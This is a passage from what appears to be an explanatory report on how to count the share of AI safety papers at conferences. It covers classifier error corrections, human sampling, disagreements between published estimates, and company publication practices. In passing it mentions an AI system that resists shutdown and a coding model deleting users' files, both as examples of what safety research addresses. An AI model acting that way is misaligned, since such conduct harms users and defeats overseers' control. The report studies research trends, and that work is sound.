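| Flagged share | 2.5% | 3.7% | 48% |
| Corrected with 2023's recall and false positive rate | 4.0% | 6.4% | 61% |
| Corrected with 2023's precision and the fraction of rejected papers that belonged that year | 4.0% | 4.9% | 24% |
| Corrected with each year's own error rates | 4.0% | 4.0% | None |

Correcting both years with 2023's recall and false positive rate makes the false trend larger. Using 2023's precision and the fraction of rejected papers that belonged in the count makes it smaller but doesn't remove it.

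Wu and Resnick (2024) explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* how these two corrections differ. One assumes that the classifier treats relevant and irrelevant items the same way in every period, which exaggerates any change in its output. The other assumes that a given classifier score always means the same probability of relevance, which mutes the change. When they simulated a weak classifier, the wrong assumption produced an estimate of 98% when the true share was 33%, and 24% when it was 60%. With a strong classifier and a true share of about 60%, the wrong assumption still gave 63% or 53%. Improving the classifier therefore makes the results depend less on an assumption that researchers often can't check.

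Borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. In a test with biology questions, the graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could put the wrong model clearly ahead. The distortion is worst when R − F is small, as it was for those graders. A good paper classifier should have a much larger R − F, but checking whether the difference has changed requires a separate test for each year.

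A trend can be too large for this problem to explain. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers rose from 0.5% of 6,946 papers in 2020 to 6.4% of 20,160 in 2025. If there were no false positives and the true share never changed, that share would have been at least 6.4% throughout, and their model would have found only about 35 of at least 445 safety papers in 2020. That would be a recall below 8%, which is very hard to believe, even with unfamiliar vocabulary.

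A smaller change in recall could still exaggerate the rise. If recall went from 40% to 80%, the true share rose roughly sixfold, from about 1.3% to 8%, instead of 13-fold. False positives are easier to rule out as the main cause. If the true share had stayed at 0.5%, more than nine in ten of the papers flagged in 2025 would have to be mistakes, and anyone who read a few dozen of them would notice.

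Researchers can also use a statistical model that allows error rates to vary. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how much of the web AI has written or edited, and lets its detectors' error rates differ between groups of pages. A paper count could let error rates differ between years and conferences, if people had labelled enough papers from each.

### Checking a count by hand

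The best way to find the error rates is to have people read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged papers, without knowing which is which.

Suppose a program has sorted 10,000 papers and flagged 500. Two people read 200 papers from each group and agree on which ones belong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the corpus | 500 | 9,500 |
| Papers read | 200 | 200 |
| Papers read that belong | 160 (80%) | 4 (2%) |
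| Estimated papers in the corpus that belong | 400 | 190 |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 370 to 425 | 74 to 478 |

The corrected total is 590 papers, or 5.9%, compared with a flagged share of 5%. Precision is 80%, and recall is 400 out of 590, or 68%.

The intervals in the table use the Wilson formula, which works better for small counts than the usual "plus or minus" calculation. Squaring the distance from each estimate to its lower limit, adding the two squares and taking the square root gives the combined lower distance. The lower distances are 30 and 116 papers, which combine to 120. The upper distances are 25 and 288, which combine in the same way to 289. This puts the total between about 470 and 879 papers, and the 95% interval for the true share is 4.7% to 8.8%.

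Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged papers. Each relevant paper in the unflagged sample stands for 47.5 papers in the corpus, so finding one more would raise the estimated share by about half a percentage point. One more relevant paper in the flagged sample would raise it by only 0.025 points.

A small sample of unflagged papers may contain no relevant ones, which makes recall look perfect. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to read fewer of the documents it rejected. In his example, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents and leaves the other 3,000 among 100,000 rejected ones. If the evaluators read 100 retrieved and 100 rejected documents, their estimate of recall averages 31%, although the true figure is 25%. About one in 20 such samples of rejected documents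 would contain nothing relevant, and recall would appear to be 100%. Estimating the share by adding up the two groups' estimated totals avoids this upward bias, because the calculation doesn't divide by an uncertain number.

The readers' mistakes also matter most among the unflagged papers. If the readers wrongly accept one unrelated paper in every 100, they will add almost one percentage point to the estimated share. It is worth having a third person check every paper from the unflagged sample that the first two accept.

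The choice of interval also matters. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Webber found that a similar interval for recall often missed the true value, and he recommends simulating many totals consistent with the samples. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation thousands of times on data drawn at random from the original sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this 10,000 times, varying both the papers and the error rates.

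### Combining model labels with a small human sample

Newer methods correct the model's count without estimating recall or the false positive rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them. People label one random sample from the whole corpus. The share of the sample they label relevant, minus the share the model labels relevant, is then added to the model's share for the corpus.

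Suppose a model flags 5% of 10,000 papers. In a random sample of 400, it flags 20 papers (5%), while human readers say that 24 (6%) belong. The model's share was one percentage point too low in the sample, so the corrected share for the corpus is 6%. This correction works for any model, and a more accurate model gives a narrower confidence interval.

If the model is bad enough, though, the interval can be wider than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by letting the data decide how much weight to give the model:

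t = h + λ(q − s)

Here h is the share of the sample that people say belongs, and s is the share that the model flags. If the weight λ is zero, the estimate does not use the model, and if λ is one, the estimate is the same as with the original method.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, using human labels for 10% of the data. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave almost useless intervals, 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The models judging the answers were poor, with an R − F of only 14 to 46 points, so the gap between the two methods should be much smaller for a good paper classifier.

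Chen and colleagues also proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no standard method is more precise than a simple weighted average. This average combines the fraction of flagged papers that belong with the fraction of unflagged papers that belong, weighting each by the size of its group, as in the worked example above. A team counting papers therefore doesn't need a more complicated formula, but it can improve its estimate by choosing which papers to read.

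The table below compares several ways of choosing 400 papers from the same corpus, assuming the estimates in the worked example are correct. In the last row, 1,000 of the unflagged papers are near misses, such as papers that the program put under reliability, and 150 of the 190 missed papers are among them.

| Papers that people read | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|
| 400 at random, ignoring the program's labels | 1.2 points |
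| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged | 0.95 points |
| 400 at random, combined with the program's labels | 0.82 points |
| 52 flagged and 348 unflagged | 0.77 points |
| 70 flagged, 125 near misses and 205 other unflagged papers | 0.57 points |

An even split is reasonable for someone who also wants to know how reliable the list of flagged papers is. Someone who wants only the share should mostly read unflagged papers, especially those that were almost flagged. Wu and Resnick likewise suggest using a classifier's scores to choose which items people label. Nobody knows the best split beforehand, but reading 50 papers from each group first would give a rough idea.

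Large corpora need larger samples when missed papers make up a smaller share of them. If people read the abstracts of 1,000 papers that the LessWrong count left outside its safety class and found 10 that belonged in it, the 95% interval for the number of missed papers would run from 290 to 980. At 89 seconds per abstract, the reading would take one person about 25 hours.

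## Why published estimates disagree

The published shares would still disagree if every count were corrected for its sorting errors, because the counts also cover different papers, years and topics. These differences don't all shift the shares in the same direction. Over roughly the same years, safety research made up a smaller share of papers at leading conferences than in AI in general. Comparing ETO's 2% for AI in general with the LessWrong count's 8.3% for leading conferences would instead suggest that the conference share was about four times as large.

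### From 2% to 8.3%

ETO's figure covers 2018–2023. The yearly totals in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* add up to 215 safety papers out of 22,661 for 2019–2023, or 0.9%. The table below shows the four steps from 2% to 8.3%.

| Step | Share afterwards | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start with ETO's estimate for 2018–2023 | 2% | |
| Use ETO's newest data, for 2019–2024 | About 3% | Years, plus ETO's revisions to its data |
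| Move to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, as Roytburg and Miller counted them | 6.0% | Mainly the corpus, but also the definition and sorting method |
| Count only frontier safety, with the LessWrong count's language model | About 2.5% | Definition and sorting method |
| Take 2026 alone | 8.3% | Years |

Ideally, each step would change only one choice, but the published data allow this only for the last one.

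The third row comes from the 2,046 papers that Roytburg and Miller selected from 33,985 at the three conferences. Their definitions and ETO's both cover robustness, explainability and bias, so the change of corpus probably accounts for much of the doubling. ETO's share also depends heavily on whose papers it covers, since the same classifier and definition give a share three times as high for American articles as for Chinese ones. ETO publishes its labels for papers in OpenAlex, so anyone could measure the effect of the corpus directly by calculating the safety share for these three conferences alone.

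The fourth row is an estimate. The LessWrong count found 576 safety papers among 28,865 from 2020 to 2024, or 2.0%. Roytburg and Miller also included ICLR's 2025 papers. If ICLR accounted for one-third of that year's papers and had an average share of safety papers, adding its papers would raise the figure to about 2.5%.

The fall from 6.0% to 2.5% comes partly from leaving out ethics and partly from a narrower definition of safety. Sorting errors probably contribute too, since when Silva and Oduro relabelled safety papers from Roytburg and Miller, they moved nearly a third to general machine learning.

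The narrower definition roughly cancels out the move to leading conferences, so most of the gap between 2% and 8.3% comes from the years.

The gap between the third row (6.0%) and Stanford HAI's figures (7.6% to 8.0% at the same three conferences in 2025) is smaller. The estimates use different years, topics and keywords, and the published data don't show how much each difference contributes.

The effect of the sorting method is the hardest to isolate because none of the main counts applied two complete methods to the same papers with the same definition. Silva and Oduro's count is the closest to a repeat of the LessWrong count. One covered ten conferences and the other three, but their safety shares for 2025 were almost the same. Choosing three or ten leading conferences therefore seems to matter little when the definition and type of method are similar.

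### A flat share and a rising one

The estimates differ most on the trend. Stanford HAI describes the share of responsible AI papers at the general conferences as flat since 2019, at about 8%. In the LessWrong count, which covers three of the same four conferences, the share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Both could be right if safety papers multiplied while fairness, privacy and explainability made up a smaller share of papers. To test this, the table below divides Stanford HAI's subtopic counts by the number of papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted.

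| Papers per 100 accepted at the three conferences | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety (Stanford HAI) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Fairness and bias (Stanford HAI) | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Transparency and explainability (Stanford HAI) | 3.3 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Privacy and data governance (Stanford HAI) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Frontier safety (LessWrong count) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

Stanford HAI's subtopic counts also include papers from AAAI, AIES and FAccT, so its rows are not true shares. They still show roughly which subtopics grew faster than the conferences.

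The explanation does not hold over the whole period. Security and safety is the only subtopic that declined relative to the number of accepted papers, while fairness nearly doubled.

The explanation works better from 2023 onwards, when security and safety grew relative to transparency and privacy, but that shift is too small to explain the difference. Between 2023 and 2025, Stanford HAI's yearly count of security and safety papers rose by 365 across six conferences, while the LessWrong count of safety papers rose by 643 across three. Stanford HAI's keywords put interpretability under transparency, but counting it with security and safety brings the increase to only 377.

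The totals for 2025 suggest the same problem. Stanford HAI's shares for the three conferences imply that it flagged between 930 and 980 of their 12,249 papers. The LessWrong count includes 744 safety papers from the same 12,249. If Stanford HAI had flagged all 744, only about 190 to 230 of its flagged papers would cover fairness, privacy, attacks on image classifiers and everything else. Those topics would have fallen from nearly 8% of accepted papers in 2019 to less than 2% in 2025, and nothing in the subtopic counts suggests such a drop.

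The keywords therefore probably miss many frontier safety papers, as expected of an old list. The other topics' share would have fallen from nearly 8% to about 5% if the keywords caught half of the 744 papers, and to about 6% if they caught a quarter.

The flat series and the rising series can then both be roughly right about the topics they capture. But the share for responsible AI as a whole, if that includes frontier safety, probably wasn't flat. Adding back the missed half would raise the 2025 share at these conferences to about 11% but would barely change the 2019 share, because the LessWrong count included only nine safety papers for that year.

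This argument assumes that most of the 744 papers are about safety. The LessWrong count's data is public, so anyone could check this by reading a sample of the papers. They could also search all 744 abstracts for Stanford HAI's 62 keywords. The fraction without a match would be the minimum that the keyword search misses.

### The same conferences under two methods

Comparing two counts of papers at the same conference removes most of the effect of using different corpora. The table below compares Roytburg and Miller's method, which uses keywords and then a language model, with Stanford HAI's.

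| Conference | Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIES | 92% | 55% |
| FAccT | 91% | 67% |
| NeurIPS | 6.7% (to 2024) | 8.0% |
| ICLR | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| AAAI | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| ICML | 5.1% (to 2024) | 7.7% |

Roytburg and Miller's shares are much higher than Stanford HAI's at the ethics conferences but lower at all four general ones. The difference in years covered doesn't seem to explain either gap. In 2024, which both counts cover, Stanford HAI's share was 69% at FAccT, 9.0% at NeurIPS and 8.2% at ICML.

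Roytburg and Miller's keywords alone matched 95% of papers at FAccT and 96% at AIES. Their language model could only remove papers, so it can't be the reason their shares are higher at these ethics conferences. Their keyword list is more than three times as long as Stanford HAI's and includes terms such as "human rights", "AI governance" and "worker surveillance", which suit papers by the lawyers and social scientists who publish there.

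The model then rejected only 29 of the 843 FAccT papers that matched. This may be because nearly all 843 are ethics research, but the batching may also have affected the result. Roytburg and Miller gave the model eight papers at a time, all from the same conference, and a borderline paper might look more like ethics research beside seven clear examples. Rerunning the papers in batches that mix conferences would test this.

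Stanford HAI's list works better at the general conferences because it includes terms that engineers routinely use, such as "differential privacy", "privacy-preserving" and "adversarial attack". Roytburg and Miller's list lacks these terms. Their definition of ethics includes privacy, so their model might well have accepted a NeurIPS paper on differential privacy, but the paper would reach the model only if its abstract contained another keyword.

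A correction based on one kind of conference can therefore widen the gap between estimates at another. At FAccT, Roytburg and Miller's share is 1.36 times Stanford HAI's. Multiplying Stanford HAI's 8.0% for NeurIPS by 1.36 gives 10.9%, which is further from Roytburg and Miller's 6.7% than the original 8.0%.

### What happens when one team tries several searches

Researchers have found that the choice of method for identifying AI papers can change the total a lot, and the list of papers even more. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) tested four methods on 72 million publications from CSET's merged corpus and checked how many papers from 13 leading AI conferences each method found.

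| Method | AI papers found | Recall at leading conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 50% |
| Subject scores, based on how closely a paper's text resembles descriptions of each field | 2.72 million | 44% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv's subject tags | 2.71 million | 81% |
| Groups of papers that cite each other | 1.73 million | 76% |

The largest of the four methods' totals was 1.6 times the smallest. Together the methods flagged 5 million papers, but only 595,000 were on all four lists. The subject scores and the classifier gave totals within 0.3% of each other, yet only 56% of the papers found by either were found by both. A close match between two published totals is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

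A larger total didn't mean better coverage of leading research. The citation groups produced the smallest total but found far more of the conference papers than the keywords or subject scores did. The classifier's 81% may overstate its coverage, because its training data included many of these papers.

The choice of method affected some countries' shares more than others. Between 13% and 14% of the papers had an American author whichever method Schoeberl and colleagues used, while China's share ranged from 35% to 44%.

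An earlier CSET comparison, *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020), also found little agreement. It counted AI articles with three methods and got totals ranging from 1.08 million to 1.73 million. The methods agreed on only 19% of the articles that any of them flagged, though agreement rose to 32% among the most-cited 1%.

Such choices can also change a study's main result. China overtook the United States in 2018 in its share of the most-cited 1% of AI articles, by CSET's count, but the Allen Institute for AI had projected that this would happen in 2025. Murdick and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap, including differences in how the two analyses defined AI, assigned articles to countries and handled ties in citation counts.

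Small changes to a search query can also greatly change the results. *A Semi-Automated Solution Approach Recommender for a Given Use Case* (2023) searched Scopus for work on AI in oncology and found 92 papers. Replacing "oncology" with "cancer" raised the number to 746, but these included only 64 of the original 92. Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning" in the original search gave 155 papers, including 53 of the original 92.

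The same words may not produce the same search in two databases. *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) searched for AI ethics papers by author keywords, the ones a paper's authors choose for it. Web of Science and ProQuest had no separate search for these, so the study searched topic and subject fields there instead.

A second round of sorting can also remove much of a total. *DeepDiveAI* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used one program to flag 9.48 million records as related to AI, then a second to cut these to 4.43 million. The first program had scored almost 99% on its own test, where the unrelated papers came from subjects such as nursing and agriculture. But its accuracy was only 70% on 1,963 computing articles labelled by experts. For safety and ethics, Roytburg and Miller's second step also cut the flagged share, from 11.6% to 6.3%.

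The search method can also change the shape of a trend. Cheng and Schintler (2026), in *When AI Classifies*, searched for papers on AI in public administration in five ways and found between 133 and 959. The search of titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science showed almost exponential growth from about 2023, while the searches using concepts and keywords assigned by OpenAlex's software showed nearly steady growth since 1980.

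That contrast resembles the one between Stanford HAI and the LessWrong count, but it probably has a different cause. Cheng and Schintler used each database's own category for public administration, so the searches began with different papers. One of the main sources of AI papers in OpenAlex's category was a technical journal on pattern recognition, which suggests that much of the work in that category is misfiled. The steady growth may partly come from computer science papers rather than public administration research.

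### Which choices matter most

The table below ranks the choices by how much they can change a share.

| Choice | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Years | LessWrong count, 2019–2023 against 2026 | 0.9% to 8.3%, or about ninefold |
| Definition | All 17 safety topics in the LessWrong count against the six closest to supervising or restraining AI | 4.2% to 0.6%, or sevenfold |
| Corpus and total | The same safety papers divided by the smallest and largest worldwide totals for AI research | 3.6% to 1.0%, or nearly fourfold |
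| Sorting method | Roytburg and Miller's keywords alone against keywords and a language model | 11.6% to 6.3%, or nearly twofold |

This order is only a rough guide, because each row depends on the comparison chosen. Years come first because frontier safety grew so quickly. They matter much less for fairness or privacy, where the definition and corpus would probably come first. A less extreme change of definition, from Roytburg and Miller's safety and ethics papers to frontier safety alone, alters the share by a factor of about two and a half, and some of that difference comes from the sorting method.

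Specialist conferences can affect an estimate much more when they make up most of the corpus, but their effect is noticeable even in a large mixed one. AIES, FAccT and SaTML make up only 1.6% of Roytburg and Miller's papers, but removing them lowers the overall share from 6.3% to 4.9%.

The sorting method has the least effect on the size of a share, but it may have the greatest effect on the trend. A change in the definition or corpus usually shows in the description of a count. When a keyword list gradually stops matching new research, the description doesn't show it because the list itself hasn't changed.

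These questions should reveal most of the differences between a new figure and the older ones:

1. **Which years does it cover?** An average over several years understates the current share of a growing subject. Compare single years where possible.
2. **Where did the borderline topics go?** Privacy, fairness, explainability and attacks on image classifiers can make up most of a "safety" total or be missing from it entirely.
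3. **How much of the total comes from specialist conferences?** Ask for the share without them.
4. **What is the share a share of?** "AI research" could mean 12,000 conference papers or nearly a million publications in a year.
5. **Did the same method sort every year?** If the keywords, model or checking changed, look for a jump in the year of the change. If nothing changed, ask whether the method still recognises the newest work.
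6. **What does the method find where the answer is nearly known?** It should flag most papers at FAccT and very few at a conference on an unrelated subject. It should also pass a test at the kind of conference that supplies most of the corpus.
7. **How many papers does it share with an earlier count?** Two lists can be the same length and have little in common. Reading 50 papers that appear on only one of them will usually show why the counts differ.

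## What a paper count shows about research effort

Most people who quote a paper count want to know about research effort, which even a perfectly accurate count doesn't measure directly. If 8% of a conference's papers are about safety, it follows that 8% of the research effort went into safety only if safety papers take as much work as other papers, researchers publish the same fraction of their safety work as of their other work, and abstracts describe the work fairly. The second condition fails most clearly at AI companies, which publish some kinds of research far more readily than others.

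### Papers that take different amounts of work

Suppose one person needs three months to write a red-teaming paper and a year to complete a study that follows chatbot users to see whether their writing gets worse. Forty red-teaming papers and ten of these user studies would then take the same amount of work, but a paper count would show four times as much research on red-teaming.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that researchers under pressure to publish may be choosing risks they can test with red-teaming and labelled examples. Harm to a person's thinking or mental health is harder to detect, because that may require following a user through many conversations. Both acknowledge that this explanation rests heavily on their own perception.

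Papers also differ in influence. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAI's 64 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 drew more citations (17,709) than Carnegie Mellon University's 878 (17,030). A single paper can change such totals. The data omit roughly 13,000 citations of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's citations by 73% without changing its number of papers, because the sample already contains an earlier version of the paper.

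These paper totals use fractional authorship, so an institution that employs half of a paper's authors gets credit for half a paper. This divides credit sensibly but doesn't measure effort, because a paper by 100 Google employees counts the same as a paper by two.

### Research that never becomes a paper

Companies and armed forces keep some of their research secret, so paper counts omit it. Activity in a technology also includes commercialising and deploying it, and ETO warns that published research is only a "single, incomplete indicator" of that activity. Semafor notes that technology companies would say safety is built into the work they do. An engineer who stops a coding model from deleting users' files may be doing safety work, but a search for safety papers won't find it.

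Some public research is not published as papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left blog posts out of their comparison because posts usually lack useful metadata. The blog Roughly Daily quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, on the "blogification" of research, in which companies announce models through posts and technical reports instead of journals. Counts that leave out such material therefore miss work on both capabilities and safety, and could overstate or understate safety's share.

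The effect is easier to predict when a company holds back research that could help its competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind has introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. A new way to train better models is an obvious candidate for such an embargo, while a method for detecting dangerous requests may be safer to share.

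The table below shows how much this could matter for an invented company that completes 100 equally demanding projects a year, 20 of them on safety.

| What the company publishes | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety share of its papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 90% of its safety projects and 10% of the others | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 90% of its safety projects and 30% of the others | 18 | 24 | 43% |

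Safety makes up 20% of the effort in every row. If the company moved from the second row to the third, it would seem to be losing interest in safety, when it had only started publishing more of its other work.

### Two counts of company publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave each title to Google's Gemini, which estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results over time.

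Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The sample is too weak to support that ranking. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post in a typical year would move its share by 17 percentage points. Finke says his study's biggest fault is treating a post on a company's front page as equivalent to an entry in a paper index. In a forum version of the study, he adds that even the 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do.

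One reader of the forum version pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment website, which the program had not searched. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there over time, the safety share on its main site would fall even if its total safety output grew. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share.

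The same reader argued that public data can't answer the question at all, since companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Finke replied that he expected successful results to appear after about six months. If he is right, the delay mostly affects the latest data. If the reader is right, the missing papers will never appear, and all three companies' safety shares are too high as measures of effort on those models.

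Strauss and colleagues compared companies and universities using a much larger sample, with 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI.

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| Other papers on generative AI | 6,104 | 2,157 |
| Safety share | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Safety share with fractional authorship | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| Share on high-risk areas of use, with fractional authorship | 6% | 4% |

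Strauss and colleagues label the second row "All Generative AI", but the numbers add up to 9,439 only if that row leaves out the safety papers. Dividing 383 by 2,157 therefore gives a company share of 18%, which is too high. The two groups' totals also add up exactly, although some papers must have authors from both, so the sample may count a few papers twice.

Their main conclusion is that companies neglect what happens after a model's release. They found that companies concentrate on alignment and testing and leave bias to universities, and that neither group has published many papers on risky areas of use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They blame commercial incentives and an ideology focused on existential risk.

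The topic counts are better evidence of a split between company and university research than of its cause. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies avoid revealing evidence of bias because it could expose them to lawsuits. If so, companies may be studying bias without publishing the results, so a lack of papers doesn't show whether they are neglecting the topic. In at least one area of AI use, companies publish proportionally more than universities. Papers on accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors, make up about 1.6% of company output and 0.8% of university output.

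The figures for risky uses are probably too low. A paper counted as medical only if it mentioned a hospital, a clinician or health insurance, so a study of how chatbots answer patients' questions could be missing. The team probably underestimates Meta's output too. The database OpenAlex contained no Anthropic papers, so the team took papers and research posts from Anthropic's website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta.

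Safety papers make up a larger share of the papers from companies than of those from universities. This could mean that companies put more of their research effort into safety, but it could equally mean that they leave more of their other research unpublished.

### Who is behind the safety papers

The LessWrong count included a search of each paper's first page and acknowledgements for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model then checked that each match was more than a passing mention. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 (56%) had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

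The decline doesn't depend on the nine papers, which are too few to be a reliable starting point. The search found about 600 links among roughly 2,300 papers over the whole period, so about a third of the papers from before 2026 had a link. The program failed to retrieve 45 of the safety papers from 2026, but even if all 45 had a link, that year's figure would rise only to 20%.

Papers linked to dedicated safety organisations rose 30-fold, from five to 150, while papers without such a link rose 200-fold, from four to 804.

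The most natural explanation for the decline is that safety has become an ordinary research subject, which people take up without joining a safety organisation or receiving funding from one. This fits ETO's data, in which the most productive organisations under its broad definition are mostly large general universities, such as Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, MIT and Stanford. But the search list may also lack newer organisations and funders, which could account for part of the decline.

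The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are credited. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, the training programme MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers evidently contribute to many papers that other organisations lead. Among philanthropic funders, authors thank Open Philanthropy most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund in 10.

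Some of the newcomers may have relabelled their existing work, which would raise the paper count without any new effort. For example, a researcher who made image classifiers more reliable in 2019 might do much the same for chatbots in 2026 and call it safety because reviewers now like the term.

Silva and Oduro's data offer some evidence that the rise in safety papers does not simply come from authors adding a sentence about safety to unrelated work. Their first screening kept any paper that might be about safety, and the second removed those in which safety was only a side note. If the rise came from such additions, the second screening should have removed a growing fraction of the candidates. Instead, the gap between the two stages stayed at about 1.5 to 2 percentage points while the safety share rose, which implies that roughly a quarter of the candidates passed the second screening in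 2020 and about four-fifths in 2025.

The test can't detect when an author has rewritten the whole abstract around safety, because the model was given only the title and abstract. A better test would take researchers whose first safety paper appeared in 2024 or 2025 and compare that paper with their earlier work. If the methods and experiments are nearly the same, the researchers have changed how they describe their work more than the work itself.

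### The case that catastrophic risk gets too little research

In the best-known use of a paper count, Bengio and colleagues cited a safety share of 1–3% as evidence that society invests heavily in making AI powerful and far less in making it safe. They argue that some problems may need breakthroughs, and that more research could make progress because there has been comparatively little so far. ETO interpreted its own figure of 2% similarly, calling safety research fast-growing but "still a drop in the bucket" of AI research.

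Silva and Oduro, who are critics of the safety movement, found that only 28 of 69,290 papers, or about one in 2,500, were on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. This figure supports this argument better than the 1–3% does, because the main weakness of the 1–3% is that it includes a lot of research unrelated to catastrophe.

One objection is that the 28 papers found in conference proceedings could be a small part of the research on these topics. Safety organisations publish much of their work as preprints and posts, and companies often report tests for dangerous capabilities in the documents that accompany a new model.

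Supporters can reply that the rest of AI research has hidden work too. If companies conceal more research on capabilities than on safety, counting everything would lower safety's share. This is a good defence of the broad 1–3% figure but a weaker one of the count of 28 papers, because control research may be unusually concentrated outside the big conferences. Running the same classification on preprints could test that.

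The rapid growth of safety papers is a harder objection to answer. Much of the growth is in topics on Bengio and colleagues' own list of research needs, which includes robustness, interpretability and honesty. This weakens the reply that the growth is in the wrong topics, because someone who defines the need broadly can't then count only the narrowest topics as meeting it.

### The case that it draws attention from present harms

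Silva and Oduro make the fullest argument from publication data that safety research has overshadowed work on harm that is already happening. Safety reached 6.4% of papers at the machine learning and language-processing conferences in 2025, compared with 4.2% for ethics. Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11% of safety abstracts and 78% of ethics abstracts, and about 1% of safety papers study people. Although there were many more safety papers in 2023–2025 than in 2020–2022, the share that mention such harm did not rise.

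Ethics research also grew. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, and the ethics share of their corpus rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. If safety research had grown at the expense of ethics research, that share should have fallen. Safety research seems to have grown mainly at the expense of other machine learning research.

A rough calculation that applies the rates of 11% and 78% to each year's papers shows why both sides can find support in the same data.

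| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics papers | 352 | 2,495 |
| Of these, papers that mention harm to people | About 250 | About 1,090 |
| Share of safety and ethics papers | 71% | 44% |
| Share of all papers | 3.6% | 5.4% |

Attention to people is falling steeply within safety and ethics research but rising across all AI research at these conferences.

For the 11% figure, Silva and Oduro did not count a paper as addressing harm to people if it mentioned only catastrophic risk, so a paper on preventing an engineered pandemic might not qualify. The low figure shows that safety papers rarely discuss particular groups or everyday harms, but their authors may still care whether people get hurt.

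Chalkidis and Søgaard's results also complicate the claim that catastrophic risk has displaced present harms as a research subject. In their count, the leading safety topics were false information and discrimination, both present harms. They argue that AI developers and researchers overlook lost skills and addiction, but they don't find that catastrophic risk has crowded these subjects out.

People who believe that safety research displaces ethics research can reply that ethics might have grown faster without the competition. Papers can't show what would have happened otherwise, but they could show whether researchers switched fields. If many people who wrote about fairness before 2023 have since written only about frontier safety, that would be much better evidence about displacement than the growth in both totals, though they may have switched voluntarily.

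Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between present and future risks, saying that the two often have similar causes and solutions. A method for finding out why a model gave a particular answer may help with both, but a study of how a welfare office uses its software is of little use to someone trying to contain a system that resists shutdown.

Both camps also argue from rarity, and by that measure their subjects are hard to tell apart.

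| Subject | Papers | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk (Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025) | 28 of 69,290 | 0.04% |
| AI's effects on users' thinking and mental health (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2025) | 10 of about 18,000 | 0.06% |
| Research that names Black or African-diaspora communities (Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025) | 77 of 69,290 | 0.11% |

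Each of these subjects makes up a tiny share of the papers, but so does almost any specific subject at a conference with thousands of papers. Arguing that one of them deserves more research requires evidence about how likely and serious the harm is, and whether further research would reduce it.
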